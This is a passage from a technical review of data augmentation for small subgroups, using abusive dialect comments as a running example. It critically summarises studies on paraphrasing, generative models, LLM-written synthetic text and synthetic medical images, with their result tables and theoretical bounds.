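4. It asks a large language model to rewrite each seed with a different sentence structure and to replace names and places with others of the same kind. "Tell our Darren to shut his gob" might become "Yon Steve wants to shut his gob, somebody tell him".
5. It filters the candidates, discarding duplicates and texts that are too long. It then keeps up to two per seed, favouring those that receive a similar prediction to the seed but have a different embedding.

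Replacing names makes the texts more varied than ordinary paraphrasing does, and the prompt also allows new details. But the reason for the label still comes mostly from the seed example. Replacement can also make the label wrong, since swapping an ethnic group for a group of football supporters might turn hate speech into an ordinary insult.

The filter would not reliably catch this. It compares the classifier's prediction for the new text with its prediction for the seed, and the seeds are the examples that are hardest for the classifier to label. If the classifier wrongly labels "Shut thi gob" as harmless, a softened version that really is harmless will get the same prediction and pass.

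Rao and colleagues compared AIA² with paraphrasing randomly chosen examples. They also tested a version that selected the same kind of seeds but copied them instead of rewriting them. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Subgroups | Random paraphrasing | AIA² with copies | AIA² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (social media posts) | 8 targeted communities | 53.7% | 56.7% | 57.7% |
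| WWW2015 (business reviews) | 10 companies | 77.0% | 78.9% | 80.9% |
| HumAID (tweets about disasters) | 5 disasters | 71.0% | 70.4% | 71.8% |

On HumAID, the advantage over random paraphrasing is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was over one point for both methods. The advantage is about four points on the other two datasets, but copying the selected seeds instead of paraphrasing them gives three of those points on HateXplain and about half of them on WWW2015. Choosing the right examples therefore seems to matter at least as much as rewriting them.

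AIA²'s advantage over other methods also depends on the classifier. Rao and colleagues repeated the tests with ModernBERT, another pretrained language model. AIA² only tied with focal loss, which adds no text, on HateXplain (54.8%) and WWW2015 (78.2%). On HumAID, it scored 69.5%, while a method that gives extra weight to examples an early model got wrong scored 70.2%.

Rao and colleagues offer more evidence that repairing label deficits is what helps. Across 39 cells in WWW2015, those whose deficits shrank most tended to gain the most accuracy (rank correlation 0.77). But copies could produce the same correlation, because they would also make the classifier predict the missing label more often.

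### How small the subgroups were

These results do not show how AIA² would perform with five examples, because the average subgroup in each dataset has more than 1,000. HateXplain has 11,996 training posts for its eight communities, WWW2015 has 12,378 reviews of ten companies, and HumAID has 10,717 tweets about five disasters. Some subgroups are smaller than average, and individual cells can be smaller still.

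The smallest dataset was RE3D, with 634 training documents from seven sources. The model's task was to mark names of people, organisations and the like. The worst group's F1 was 60.5 with AIA² and 59.6 with random paraphrasing, a difference well within the variation between runs. The documents formed 8 to 10 slices, averaging fewer than 80 documents each, but AIA² ignores slices with fewer than 100 examples on the grounds that their statistics are unreliable.

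The company's 20 dialect comments are too few to form a slice of that size. They would probably be spread among larger slices by topic, and those slices' totals would not reveal a shortage of abusive dialect comments. Random paraphrasing would also reach few of them. If the company paraphrased 1,000 of its 10,000 comments at random, it would select, on average, only 0.5 comments from the abusive dialect cell.

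Lowering the minimum to 20 would not change much. The number of new texts that AIA² adds to a slice in each round is

(slice size)^0.8 × total deficit × 0.2,

rounded up and capped at 80. For a slice made up of the 20 dialect comments, with a deficit of 0.25, this comes to one new comment per round, or about six over the whole of training.

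## Fitting a generator to the subgroup's own examples

Paraphrases of the five abusive dialect comments describe the same five situations. A generator models how a whole set of examples varies, so it could also produce comments about other situations. The company would fit a generator to its comments, generate 4,990 abusive comments in the dialect and add them to the training data. If the generator was trained only on the company's comments, the information limit described earlier still applies, so any gain would have to come from smoothing or from patterns that the dialect comments share with the other 9,980.

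### How a generator is fitted and sampled

Researchers mostly use three designs:

- A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into synthetic examples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an example is real. As training alternates between them, the discriminator gets better at spotting synthetic examples, and the generator gets better at producing ones that the discriminator rates as real. CTGAN is a version for tables that can produce rows with a requested value in one column, such as "dialect".
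- A diffusion model learns to remove noise. A program adds random noise to real examples, and a network learns to estimate the originals. To produce a new example, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps.
- A language model predicts each word from the words before it. Fine-tuning continues its training on the chosen examples, after which it writes new ones word by word. It can also handle tables if a program first turns each row into a sentence such as "age is 29, class is 0".

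A fine-tuned language model is the natural choice for comments. GANs and diffusion models mostly produce numbers or images, so the company would have to apply them to embeddings, and the new embeddings might not correspond to any sentence, as with SMOTE.

The company can fit a separate generator to each cell, or fit one generator to all 10,000 comments and give it the cell as an extra input.

### How generators fail on few examples

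A generator fitted to the five comments alone can memorise them, and all three designs favour memorisation. A language model's training loss is lowest when the model gives each of the five comments a probability of one fifth and every other comment zero. A GAN's discriminator cannot tell exact copies from the originals.

The reason is less obvious for a diffusion model. Suppose the five comments have 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 words, and the model has to estimate the original length from a noisy value of 6.8. Its best estimate is an average of the five lengths, weighted by how likely each is to produce 6.8. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the weights are about 83% for 6 and 17% for 8, so the estimate is 6.3. If the standard deviation is 0.2, almost all the weight is on 6. A perfectly trained model therefore ends at one of the five original lengths once it has removed all the noise. New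 values appear only because real networks fit their data imperfectly, and there is no reason to expect those imperfections to resemble the dialect.

Generators can also leave out some kinds of example, a failure known as mode dropping. A GAN's generator can do well without producing any threats, because the discriminator scores only the examples that the generator produces. Language models lose rare wordings partly through their sampling settings. *Theoretical Foundations of Synthetic Oversampling and Augmentation* (Nakada, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used two common settings. A temperature of 0.7 raises each word's probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results, and a cutoff keeps only the most likely words, up to a total probability of 90%. If a model gave "daft" a 95% chance of coming next and "mardy" 5%, the temperature would lower "mardy" to about 1.5%, and the cutoff would then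 remove it. Such settings make each comment more plausible but reduce the variety of the whole set.

A single generator fitted to all 10,000 comments is less likely to memorise the five, but it may copy the majority instead. Only five of its examples show how the input "abusive, dialect" should change a comment, and in training batches of 32, fewer than 2 in 100 would contain any of them. The generator might learn to ignore the dialect part of the input and write abuse in standard English. Adding the generated comments to the training set would then make the dialect look harmless by comparison, as paraphrases in standard English do. The company could train the generator on the five comments more often, but that would also make them easier to memorise.

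### Generator bias and sampling error

Nakada and colleagues separate two sources of error that arise when synthetic examples fill every group to the size of the largest. The first is generator bias. For a group *g* and a classifier with parameters θ, it is

*B_g*(θ) = average loss on synthetic examples − average loss on real examples.

The bias is zero if the synthetic and real examples have the same distribution. How much it matters depends on the imbalance ratio, which is the share of the filled group that is synthetic:

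ρ_*g* = (*n*_max − *n_g*)/*n*_max.

This is 0.999 for the abusive dialect cell and zero for the largest cell.

Their first theorem compares the classifier trained on the filled dataset, θ̂, with an ideal classifier θ*, which minimises the true average loss when all groups count equally. The excess risk for a group is the difference between their expected losses on that group:

*R_g*(θ̂) − *R_g*(θ*) = −∇*R_g*(θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *b* + sampling error + smaller terms,

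where *b* is the average of ρ_*g*∇*B_g*(θ*) over all the groups.

The gradient, ∇, describes how a quantity changes as the parameters change. The gradient of the bias measures how strongly the synthetic examples pull the classifier away from the ideal, and the imbalance ratio scales that pull by the amount of synthetic data. *H* is the curvature of the average loss, and the same pull moves the parameters further when the loss is nearly flat. ∇*R_g* converts that movement into a change in the group's loss.

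The sampling error is of order 1/√(*Gn*_max), where *G* is the number of groups. For the comments, this is 1/√19,980, as if the company had nearly 20,000 independent examples. The shortage of dialect comments now affects the result through the bias, which depends on what a generator could learn from five dialect comments.

In the earlier example, four of the five comments contained "tha", so a generator fitted to them might use the word in 80% of its comments. If the true share is 60%, generating more comments reduces the sampling error, but the bias stays at 20 percentage points.

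The second theorem covers the case where the company keeps going and adds *N* more synthetic examples to every group, giving them a total weight of α in the loss. It bounds the excess average loss by a constant multiple of two parts:

- bias: the average over groups of [(1 − α)ρ_*g* + α] × (‖∇*B_g*‖² + a smaller term)
- variance: (1 − α)²*V*/(*Gn*_max) + α²*V*′/(*GN*)

*V* and *V*′ measure how much the loss gradients vary between examples. The bias is squared because the ideal classifier minimizes the average loss, so a small shift away from it raises that loss only slightly. The ideal classifier usually doesn't minimize each group's own loss, so the bias is not squared in the first theorem.

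*N* appears only in the last term of the variance. Nakada and colleagues set α to 1/3 in their experiments. At that value, unlimited synthetic data would remove the last term but leave (2/3)², or 44%, of the variance the filled dataset started with. The bias would not shrink, and its weight for the largest group would rise from 0 to 1/3, so the extra examples would add generator bias to a group that already had enough real data.

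### What the theorems assume

Both theorems assume that the generator bias shrinks towards zero as the total amount of real data grows. This is reasonable if every group grows, but the company could collect another million standard-English comments and still have only five examples of dialect abuse. The theorems describe large samples and don't include an estimate of the bias when there are only five examples.

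Nakada and colleagues support the assumption with a third theorem, about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They prove that a transformer exists whose output approaches the true distribution exponentially fast as the number of examples in its prompt increases. But this transformer must already contain a list of candidate distributions that includes the true one, so the examples are only needed to identify it. The theorem also doesn't show that training would produce such a transformer.

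Even then, the proof requires far more than five examples. Two of its conditions together require the number of examples to exceed a constant times (log *d*)⁶/δ², where *d* is the number of distinct values in the vocabulary and δ measures how different the candidates are. The constant is unspecified and might be small, but with only 100 values and a δ of 1, (log *d*)⁶/δ² is already about 9,500.

The theorems also assume that the real training examples are independent of the synthetic ones. This assumption fails if the generator learned from the same examples that the classifier trains on. Nakada and colleagues suggest splitting the data between the generator and the classifier. The company could give three abusive dialect comments to the generator and two to the classifier, but a generator with three examples would probably be more biased than one with five.

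Ma and colleagues avoid the split by proving bounds that hold when the same real examples train both models. Reusing the examples increases the sampling error in these bounds by only a logarithmic factor, but the generator's error remains.

### Why the smallest cell matters most

Ma and colleagues aim to reduce the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between two groups' true positive rates. If the company's classifier caught 90% of the other abusive comments but only 1 of the 5 dialect ones, the gap would be 0.7. A small gap doesn't always mean the classifier works well, since one that flags nothing has a gap of zero. In Ma and colleagues' simulations without augmentation, the gap shrank under the most extreme imbalance because the classifier missed more positives in both groups.

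They measure a generator's error in each cell by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the synthetic and real distributions assign to the same event. A generator that only repeats the five comments has a distance close to 1, because every synthetic comment is one of those five and a new real comment almost never is.

When every cell is filled to the size of the largest, the overall generator error ε is a weighted sum of the cells' errors ε_*c*:

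ε = Σ ε_*c*(*n*_max − *n_c*)/(4*n*_max).

For the company, the weight is about 0.25 for each of the two dialect cells, 0.0005 for the other harmless comments and zero for the other abusive ones. The abusive dialect cell needs the most synthetic comments and has the fewest real ones to learn from, so its error is likely to be the largest and also gets the largest weight.

Ma and colleagues prove two guarantees for an ideal classifier that learns the synthetic distribution perfectly. The first is that, under certain conditions, full balancing narrows the equal-opportunity gap by at least a fixed gain minus a constant times √ε. Because of the square root, cutting the generator error ε to a quarter only halves the subtracted term. The second guarantee is that the classifier's error rate on evenly balanced data is at most 2ε above the best possible. If the distances were 0.4 for abusive dialect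 comments and 0.3 for harmless ones, ε would be about 0.175, and the error rate could be as much as 35 percentage points above the best possible. Drawing more synthetic comments from the same generator would not improve either guarantee.

But a large ε doesn't prove that augmentation will fail. SMOTE places its points on lines between real examples, where continuous data almost never fall, so its distance can be as large as 1. SMOTE still narrowed the gap in the simulations.

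Ma and colleagues reduced a cell from 1,500 examples to 30 in one simulation, and a whole group from 3,000 to 60 in another. Filling the cells with synthetic points narrowed the gap over most of the range, but the results became unstable near the smallest sizes. The points came from SMOTE and ADASYN, a variant that adds more points around examples that are hard to classify. The simulations therefore don't show how well a GAN or a diffusion model would work with 30 examples, and the company has only five.

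### Choosing how much to add to each cell

Filling every cell to the same size may not be the best use of an imperfect generator. It also need not close the gap, because abuse in the dialect may be harder to recognise even when it is equally common in the training data. Ma and colleagues therefore propose ACASA (Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation), which searches for the amount to add to each cell:

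1. Divide the real data into several parts, usually three. For each part, fit the generators to the others.
2. Start with no synthetic examples and measure the gap and the error rate on the held-out real examples.
3. Try adding or removing synthetic examples in one cell at a time, in fixed steps such as a fifth of the largest cell's size.
4. Discard any change that raises the error rate too far above its starting level. Of the rest, make the change that gives the smallest gap, provided that it improves the gap by more than a set threshold.
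5. Repeat until no change qualifies. Then search nearby combinations of amounts, and stop if none of them qualifies either.
6. Refit the generators to all the real data and train the final classifier.

They tested the method on simulated data with cells of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 3,000 examples. The table gives averages over 200 runs, with accuracy measured on balanced test data.

| Training data | Equal-opportunity gap | Accuracy |
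|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.280 | 61.9% |
| All cells balanced by weights | 0.236 | 73.5% |
| All cells balanced by SMOTE | 0.214 | 75.6% |
| ACASA with weights | 0.167 | 73.1% |
| ACASA with SMOTE | 0.145 | 75.3% |

Weights without synthetic examples provided most of the gain in accuracy. Choosing the amounts narrowed the gap more than switching from weights to SMOTE did.

Ma and colleagues tried a diffusion model only on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They fitted one model to all four combinations of sex and outcome. When ACASA set the amounts, the diffusion model and SMOTE reached similar gaps under a limit on accuracy, but the diffusion model reached the smallest gap under a limit on a different performance measure. Models trained on fully balanced data sometimes predicted worse than models trained on the original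 data after the researchers adjusted the thresholds for each sex.

The company would struggle to use ACASA because the method needs real examples to measure the gap. The five abusive dialect comments would be split two, two and one across three parts, so the measured true positive rate in each part could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Changing the prediction for one comment might change whether the method adds another 999 synthetic comments.

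### Where the generator's own examples came from

Some of the most favourable results come from experiments in which the generator was trained on far more real data than the classifier. Nakada and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and compared its synthetic rows with duplication and SMOTE on one simulated and three real datasets. The table below gives results for classifiers trained on 100 real minority and 600 real majority examples. The score is the average of the two classes' cross-entropy losses, which penalise confident mistakes heavily. Lower scores are better.

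| Dataset | No oversampling | Copies | SMOTE | GPT-2 rows | GPT-2 rows, plus 600 more per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1.357 | 1.330 | 1.222 | 0.738 | 0.673 |
| Gender, from facial features | 0.147 | 0.143 | 0.150 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| Diabetes, hospital readmission | 1.897 | 1.827 | 1.807 | 1.084 | 0.942 |
| Adult, income | 1.149 | 1.080 | 1.036 | 0.604 | 0.557 |

The apparent improvement is large, but the fine-tuning used all the training data, which was 70% of each dataset. For Adult, that is about 34,000 rows, while the classifiers without GPT-2 had 700. The synthetic rows therefore drew on data from outside those 700 rows.

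A classifier that gave every case a probability of 50% would score 0.69. Every method did worse than that on the diabetes data, and on the simulated data only the scores in the last column were better. Part of the gain may therefore have come from synthetic rows making the classifier less overconfident, which recalibration could also do.

Nakada and colleagues repeated the tests with only 200 rows for fine-tuning, 100 from each class, and GPT-2 still beat the other methods. But in one version they excluded the classifier's rows from those 200, and in the other they drew the 200 at random from the whole training set. In the simulated dataset, a random 100 of about 2,800 minority rows would include only three or four of the classifier's 100. So the generator still supplied information from roughly 100 real minority examples that the classifier didn't have. None of these tests shows what a generator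 can add when it has only the classifier's own data.

A medical-imaging experiment has the same difficulty. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest CT slices. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, a diffusion model pretrained on general images, to generate slices from descriptions of a patient's age, sex and diagnosis. They then generated 40,000 slices, 2,000 for each combination of sex, diagnosis and one of five age bands.

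They scored the classifiers by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. In this study, a "cell" is a combination of sex and age band, with both diagnoses pooled.

| Training data | Mean MCC | Worst-cell MCC |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 500 real slices mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.70 | 0.16 |
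| 40,000 real slices mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| All real slices mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices first, then 585 real | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the synthetic slices harm a classifier with 500 real ones and become useful at about 20,000. However, at every size they compare against the classifier trained on all 58,499 real slices. They don't report a classifier trained on 500 real slices alone, which might have scored even lower. The crossover shows that training on 20,000 real slices plus 40,000 synthetic ones gave about the same mean MCC as training on 58,499 real ones.

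Ibrahim and colleagues trained the generator on another 62,829 real slices, from 644 patients outside the classifier's training set. The rise in worst-cell MCC from 0.17 to 0.33 is therefore evidence that adding information from other patients helps, but adding those real slices directly might have worked better. They also appear to have tested the classifiers on the same slices. If so, the synthetic slices may have carried details of the test patients into training, and the gain could be smaller on new patients.

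The order of training also made a large difference. Training on a mix of 500 real slices and the synthetic ones gave a worst-cell MCC of 0.16, while training on the same synthetic slices first and then fine-tuning on 585 real ones gave 0.52. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the real slices can't correct the generator's errors in the mix because the synthetic ones outnumber them 80 to 1. Fine-tuning on the real slices at a lower learning rate lets them adjust the decision boundary. Any leak from the test patients would affect both schedules, so this comparison is more trustworthy than the one with real data alone. A company with a biased generator could try the same order, although five comments are far fewer than 585 slices.

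The generator may also have had trouble producing the requested subgroups. A separate classifier recovered the requested sex in about 85% of synthetic slices but the requested age band in only 33 to 37%, where random guessing would score 20%. Some slices meant to show a rare age band may have looked like a more common one, or age may be hard to read from a single slice. Measuring the same classifier's accuracy on real slices would help distinguish these explanations.

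### Comparisons with simpler methods

A fairer test gives every method the same examples. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (Kumar and Rose, 2026) compared weighting, duplication, SMOTE and CTGAN in simulations with 5,000 training rows, two groups and five features. Kumar and Rose ran each setting 1,000 times and trained logistic regression, random forest and neural network classifiers.

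When the features predicted the outcome in the same way in both groups, every method only added noise, because the classifier had already learned the right rule for the smaller group from the larger one. When the rules differed, weighting, duplication and SMOTE all improved the AUC for the underrepresented group, but CTGAN had much less effect.

A likely reason is that copies preserve the relationship between features and outcome in the smaller group, while CTGAN has to learn it. Suppose "daft" is friendly in the dialect and insulting elsewhere. A copied greeting containing "daft" keeps its harmless label. But if most of the generator's training examples containing the word are insults, it may produce dialect comments in which "daft" is abusive, and training on those would again teach the classifier to treat the word as an insult.

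CTGAN also did badly in a small test by Nakada and colleagues, in which the classifiers had only 50 real training rows, 10 of them from the minority. Adding an equal number of CTGAN rows raised the error rate from 9% to 20% on a gender dataset and from 24% to 28% on a diabetes dataset. Rows from GPT-4, a much larger pretrained model, lowered it on both. The results varied widely across the five repetitions, especially on the gender data, and it is unclear which rows they fitted CTGAN to. But the error rose each time they added more CTGAN rows, as it would if generator bias were the main problem.

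Kumar and Rose also compared the methods for predicting which patients admitted with heart failure would die in hospital. They trained classifiers on records from a Boston medical centre and from Stanford, then tested them on later Stanford patients. The effect of augmentation on fairness depended on the type of classifier and on how closely the test patients resembled the training data. A hospital therefore can't assume that a gain measured elsewhere will hold for its own patients.

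## Generating examples from a pretrained model's knowledge

Five comments are too few to train a generator, but a large language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, possibly including some in the dialect. The company can prompt it for new comments without training it further. If the model has learned how speakers of the dialect insult each other, its comments may include words and situations that are missing from the company's data.

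### What the model must already have learned

This is external augmentation, so it is limited by how much the pretrained model has learned about this dialect, not by the information in the five comments. He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023) acknowledge in *Targeted Data Generation* that their method cannot help groups that the language model doesn't represent. A small regional dialect may be one of them, since training corpora systematically underrepresent dialects, according to Dhingra's (2026) review, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*.

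Suppose 60% of all abusive comments in the dialect contain "tha", but four of the company's five (80%) do. The company adds 4,990 synthetic comments. If the language model uses "tha" in 60% of them, the enlarged cell matches the dialect better than the original five comments. If the model confuses the dialect with a neighbouring one and uses "tha" in only 10%, the share in the cell falls to about 10%. The five real comments can't correct this error because they make up only 0.1% of the cell.

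A speaker of the dialect could read a sample and spot invented words or phrases from the wrong region, but would find it harder to tell whether the batch has the right proportions, such as whether "tha" should appear in 60% or 90% of the comments.

### Describing the group or showing examples

In zero-shot generation, the prompt only describes what the company wants, such as an abusive website comment in the dialect of a named region. In few-shot generation, the prompt also includes real examples. Zero-shot generation leaves all five real comments free for testing, but the model has to supply everything the description omits, including the usual length and spelling of such comments. Real examples show these features, but the model may imitate the examples too closely.

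In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) had open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters write training data for four language tasks, including sentiment and emotion classification. One prompt gave only basic instructions and a typical length, while others added two to six real examples. They then trained a classifier on each set and recorded how confidently and consistently it predicted each text's label during training. Adding examples made no consistent difference to these measures.

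This is weak evidence that examples are useless. Every prompt of a given type contained the same examples, so they could add little variety, and the measures reflect how easy a text is to learn, not how much it improves a classifier. More worryingly, classifiers trained only on synthetic sentences, from four different models, reached 38.3 to 43.0% accuracy on a five-level sentiment task, compared with 58.1% for those trained on human-written sentences. Many of the synthetic texts were also near-duplicates, and Lago and colleagues often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text as they needed.

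### Five seed examples for each new text

*The Synthetic Imputation Approach* (Timoneda, 2025) gets more variety by changing the examples in every prompt. For each new text, a program draws five real examples at random. GPT-4o then writes a text that keeps what the five have in common but differs from them in content, sentence structure, names and places. A researcher checks that the results are on topic and not repetitive.

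Timoneda tested this on two tasks: recognising nostalgic sentences in party manifestos, and recognising speeches that leaders gave to foreign audiences. The full datasets contained 151 nostalgic sentences and 218 international speeches. For each test, Timoneda kept only some of these and replaced most or all of the rest with synthetic texts. The table gives F1 for these two categories.

| Task | Real examples kept | Real examples only | With synthetic texts | Full real dataset |
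|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nostalgia | 50 | 0.471 | 0.851 | 0.822 |
| Nostalgia | 75 | 0.655 | 0.829 | 0.822 |
| Speeches | 50 | 0.561 | 0.923 | 0.895 |
| Speeches | 75 | 0.732 | 0.902 | 0.895 |
| Speeches | 100 | 0.784 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Speeches | 150 | 0.847 | 0.893 | 0.895 |

Timoneda concludes that 75 real examples plus synthetic ones are as good as the full real dataset. With 50 real examples, the scores are more than 3% higher than with the full dataset. Timoneda considers the excess illusory, because synthetic texts resemble each other and are therefore easy to recognise, and suggests that researchers lower their reported scores by the expected inflation of 2 to 4%. Timoneda also advises against starting with fewer than 50 examples, but did not test smaller numbers.

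Synthetic texts can inflate the score only if some of them are in the test data. The experiments used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest, and the synthetic texts appear to have been in both parts. This also weakens the result at 75, where 76 of the 151 nostalgic texts were synthetic. A classifier that caught 95% of the synthetic texts but only 70% of the real ones would catch 83% overall, which looks the same as catching 83% of the real texts. Also, if the program generated the texts before splitting the data, about 4 in 10 synthetic texts would have at least one seed example in any given test portion.

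The large gains over using real examples alone also need a better comparison. In the smallest nostalgia test, the classifier without synthetic texts had 50 nostalgic sentences and 1,049 others. Copying the 50 would also have reduced this imbalance, but Timoneda did not test plain copies. The alternative method in the experiments, which masks some words and has a language model replace them, scored 0.982 on the same test, far above the 0.822 from the full real dataset. This shows how misleading these scores can be when the synthetic texts are close to the originals.

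### How quickly the seeds run out

The number of different sets of five that a program can draw from *n* examples is

*n*!/(5!(*n* − 5)!).

Fifty examples can form 2,118,760 sets of five, 20 can form 15,504, 10 can form 252, and five can form only one. Every prompt for the abusive dialect cell would therefore contain the same five comments, perhaps in a different order, and the new comments would differ only through the language model's randomness. Shorter prompts would help little, because five comments can form only 31 groups of one to five comments.

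The two million sets overstate the variety available with 50 examples, since they all draw on the same 50 texts. The number of prompts each seed appears in is more informative. Timoneda generated 101 nostalgic sentences from 50 originals, so each original appeared in about 10 prompts. To fill its cell, the company would put each of its five comments into all 4,990 prompts, so a single mislabelled or untypical comment could influence every synthetic one.

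The company could instead vary the rest of the prompt. For example, it could take a different topic for each prompt from its 4,995 other abusive comments and use the five dialect comments only to show the style. The generated examples would cover more situations, but the company would still have to guess whether dialect speakers argue about the same things as everyone else.

### Stereotyped and uniform text

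Even a model that has learned about a group may write about it narrowly. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked five open models to write self-descriptions and social media profiles as members of 15 groups, each combining a gender with a race or ethnicity. They collected 100 responses to each prompt and measured diversity by the average distance between the responses' embeddings. They also counted marked words, which appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group of white or male personas.

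Self-descriptions by nonbinary personas were generally the least varied and had the most marked words, while those by male personas were among the most varied. Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas also had less varied responses and more marked words than other ethnic groups. Every prompt was in English, but up to 10.5% of the responses for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for other ethnic groups.

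Prompts that implied a group through a name, such as "Ms. Hernandez", led to fewer stereotypes than prompts that stated the group directly. Presenting the persona's details as answers in an interview also helped. Larger models did not do better. OLMo-2-7B gave the best results overall, ahead of a Llama model ten times its size.

*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025) also found that models wrote more negatively about bisexual and nonbinary people and focused on the hardships in their lives. The three models dated from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

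Dialect is harder to judge than a self-description, because text in a dialect should contain distinctive words. A model might exaggerate the dialect by putting "tha", "gormless" and "mardy" into every comment, when most speakers use one such word at a time and write the rest in standard English. Kulynych and colleagues cite a warning that synthetic data may produce "caricatures" of minority groups in this way.

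### Whether stereotyped text harms classifiers

Neither Lutz's team nor Ostrow's tested whether the generated text would make good training data. Lutz's team trained a classifier on it, but only to measure how easily the groups' texts could be told apart. How much a caricature harms a classifier probably depends on whether it appears under one label or both. Suppose the company generates only abusive dialect comments, with four or five dialect words each, while the 15 real harmless comments have one or two each. The classifier could learn that heavy dialect indicates abuse and flag friendly greetings written in it. If the company also generated harmless comments with the same kind of prompt, both labels would have the same exaggeration and this shortcut would disappear. The classifier might still do badly on comments in a lighter dialect.

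*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) studies a related problem and reports that disparities between demographic groups grew when language models trained repeatedly on synthetic text, even while standard measures of language modelling improved or held steady. The effect was strongest when the models trained on their own output over several rounds, whereas the company would add synthetic comments only once.

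*In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) found that when a language model generates tables from examples in a prompt, biased examples make the tables less fair, even if only a fraction of the examples are biased. That bias came from the examples, not from what the model had already learned about a group. In *Cyborg Data* (2025), a study of automated essay scoring, training sets with more synthetic data led to lower grades for every demographic group, not just the small ones.

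At least one paper, *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026), found instead that patent texts written by language models helped rare labels more than common ones. But these labels are types of patent, not social groups, and there may be no stereotypes of them. Harm from stereotyped text is therefore plausible, but none of these studies tests it directly.

### Medical images that improved fairness

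The most prominent success for small groups comes from medical imaging. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on three kinds of image and added synthetic images to the classifiers' training data. Kulynych and colleagues' earlier explanation, that the generator learned from images of the setting where the classifier would be used, fits only one of the three tasks.

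Ktena and colleagues trained a classifier to identify skin conditions, using labelled images of patients in Hawaii and California. Their diffusion model also learned from unlabelled images from Australia and Colombia, where they later tested the classifier. In the hardest version, the labelled data included at most 100 images of patients of the rarer sex. Adding synthetic images increased the share of skin cancers the classifier detected by 27.3% over the baseline for patients like those in the labelled data, and by 63.5% for the Australian patients. The sex that was rare in the labelled data was common in the Australian data, so the diffusion model had probably learned from far more than 100 images of that group.

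In the chest X-ray experiment, Ktena and colleagues tested how well the classifier transferred to a dataset that wasn't used in training. The generator and the classifier both learned from the same collection of 201,055 X-rays, although the generator also used cases with uncertain labels. Synthetic images still raised the average AUC on the new dataset by 5.2% and narrowed the gap between the sexes by 44.6%. Information from the new setting can't explain this gain, so smoothing is a more likely cause. A generator has much more to smooth in a collection of that size than in five comments.

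In the third task, detecting cancer in tissue samples, the simple method of randomly changing the images' colours provided most of the benefit. Combining colour changes with synthetic images improved accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital by 48.5% over a classifier with no augmentation, but by only 3.2% over a classifier that used colour changes alone.

A later study shows how a generator can fail for the smallest group even when it helps overall. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) adapted the pretrained image generator Stable Diffusion to about 68,000 real chest X-rays and generated over 565,000 synthetic ones. Training classifiers on the synthetic X-rays first and then on real ones improved performance by 6.5% across the test datasets and reduced the gap between groups in missed diagnoses by 19.3%. Mixing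 the two improved performance by 2.7%. Ibrahim's team found the same advantage for training on synthetic images first.

Moroianu and colleagues requested about 155,900 images for each of four racial groups. They kept an image only if separate classifiers recognised the requested sex, race and age, and gave up on a request after repeated failures. Almost every request succeeded for White, Black and Hispanic patients. For Asian patients, who had the fewest real X-rays (2,452), about 37% of requests failed. The classifier that checked race may be partly responsible, but the process still worked worst for the group that most needed more images. The filtering may also have made the remaining images more uniform by removing untypical ones that the classifiers didn't recognise.

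### Injury photographs that did not beat simple edits

*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (Zhang, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem much closer to the company's. The researchers wanted to recognise injuries in photographs from simulated disasters, in which actors and mannequins wore makeup imitating wounds. After removing unclear images, they had 362 photographs of 211 subjects. Four hours of work typically produced only 8 to 16 more usable photographs. They divided the photographs into training and test sets for each of five tasks, such as detecting severe bleeding, and enlarged every class in the training set to 2,000 images.

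They compared seven generative methods, mainly against AugMix, which needs no generator. AugMix applies random alterations such as rotation to a real image and blends the results. Three of the seven methods make new versions of individual real photographs. Three others adapt a generator to the whole training set and then sample from it. The last, OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5, received only written descriptions with varied ages, genders and backgrounds.

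No method consistently beat AugMix on all five tasks. The table gives the macro-recall of a ResNet classifier trained on the enlarged sets. Macro-recall is the share of examples the classifier gets right in each class, averaged across classes.

| Method | Source of each new image | Average change from AugMix (points) | Range over five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | One real photograph | +6.7 | −4.2 to +32.6 |
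| Img2Img with DreamBooth | One real photograph | +4.2 | −0.9 to +9.3 |
| Img2Img | One real photograph | +3.8 | −9.7 to +21.8 |
| DreamBooth | Adapted generator | −2.2 | −8.2 to +2.3 |
| StyleGAN2 | Adapted generator | −2.2 | −20.5 to +8.6 |
| Stable Diffusion | Adapted generator | −4.7 | −9.5 to +0.1 |
| gpt-image-1.5 | Written description | −13.7 | −26.9 to +4.7 |

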